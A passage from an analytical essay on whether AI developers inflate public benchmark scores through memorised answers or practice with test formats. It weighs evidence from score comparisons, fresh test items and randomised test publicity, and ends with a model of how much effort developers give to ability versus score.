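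Two choices about the data probably weaken the test further. Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for a general measure of capability, but it removes some of the most likely cases of benchmark-targeted effort. The comparison group may also include benchmarks that developers trained for without publishing a score.

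Even so, other results in the paper count against the view that scores mostly reflect gaming. A single capability number per model explains about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This would be surprising if each developer had inflated a different set of scores by large and unrelated amounts. The same number predicts how long a software task each model can complete, with an R² of 0.85.

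The null result is consistent with the findings about training on the test task. Practice with multiple-choice questions can raise scores on publicised and unpublicised benchmarks alike, in which case a comparison between the two groups would show no difference.

### From scores back to effort

Outsiders mostly see scores, and several causes can produce the same score. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their other scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for SWE-bench or made them better at programming in general. A benchmark that covers only part of programming could also favour one model's particular strengths.

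New tests can separate some of these explanations, depending on what they keep the same.

| Reason for a high public score | New questions in the same format | Same knowledge in a new format | Real work in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorised answers** | Advantage disappears | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| **Practice with the format** | Remains | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| **A lucky variant or test run** | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
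| **Real skill in a narrow field** | Remains | Remains | Remains |

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI made the first of these comparisons, using about 1,200 new problems written in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored only slightly lower. Memorising problems therefore added little to the leading models' GSM8K scores. Practice with that kind of problem could still have raised them, because the new problems had the same style.

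A private test is harder to interpret if its content also differs from the public test's. A model that scores 80 on a public coding benchmark and 70 on a company's private one may have been trained for the public test, or the company may have written harder tasks. Comparing other models' scores helps, since harder tasks should lower every model's score. But every score will also fall if all developers have prepared equally for the public benchmark.

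Even an exact measure of inflation wouldn't show how much effort produced it. If *b* units of benchmark-targeted work add √*b* points, an inflation of 2 points took 4 units. If they add 2√*b* points, it took only 1 unit, and copying the test questions might have taken almost no work. An outsider would need the return curve to infer effort from points, and that curve depends on the developer's data and methods.

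### Evidence that would separate the causes

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports an overlap check that covered identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning, so copying is a less likely explanation for a high score. To measure how much the training tasks raised general ability, the developer would have to train the same model with and without them, then compare the two versions on command-line work unlike any of the benchmarks.

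Evaluators could learn more by choosing at random which tests to publicise. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, developers chose which scores to publish, and they may have chosen benchmarks that already suited their models. Suppose an evaluator writes two versions of a test, in different formats, for each of twenty fields, and announces one version in ten randomly chosen fields. A year later, scores have risen by 8 points on the announced tests, by 5 on the secret versions in the same fields, and by 2 in the other fields. Publicity has then raised real ability by about 3 points and inflated the announced scores by another 3. The Kenyan trial of teacher bonuses similarly compared exams that counted towards the reward with exams that didn't.

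Only a developer's own records of staff time, computing power and data purchases show its effort directly. Even these would be ambiguous, because one batch of training data can improve both ability and benchmark scores. Decisions that improve one but worsen the other would be more informative. Suppose a developer chooses between two data mixtures and picks the one that scores 2 points higher on a public benchmark but 1 point lower on its private test of customers' work. If that private test measures ability well, the choice implies that *m*, the direct reward for ability, is less than twice *p*, the reward for score. An auditor who saw enough such choices could estimate the ratio of *m* to *p*. In the one-developer model, that ratio determines how the developer divides its effort when total effort is fixed and the returns are known.
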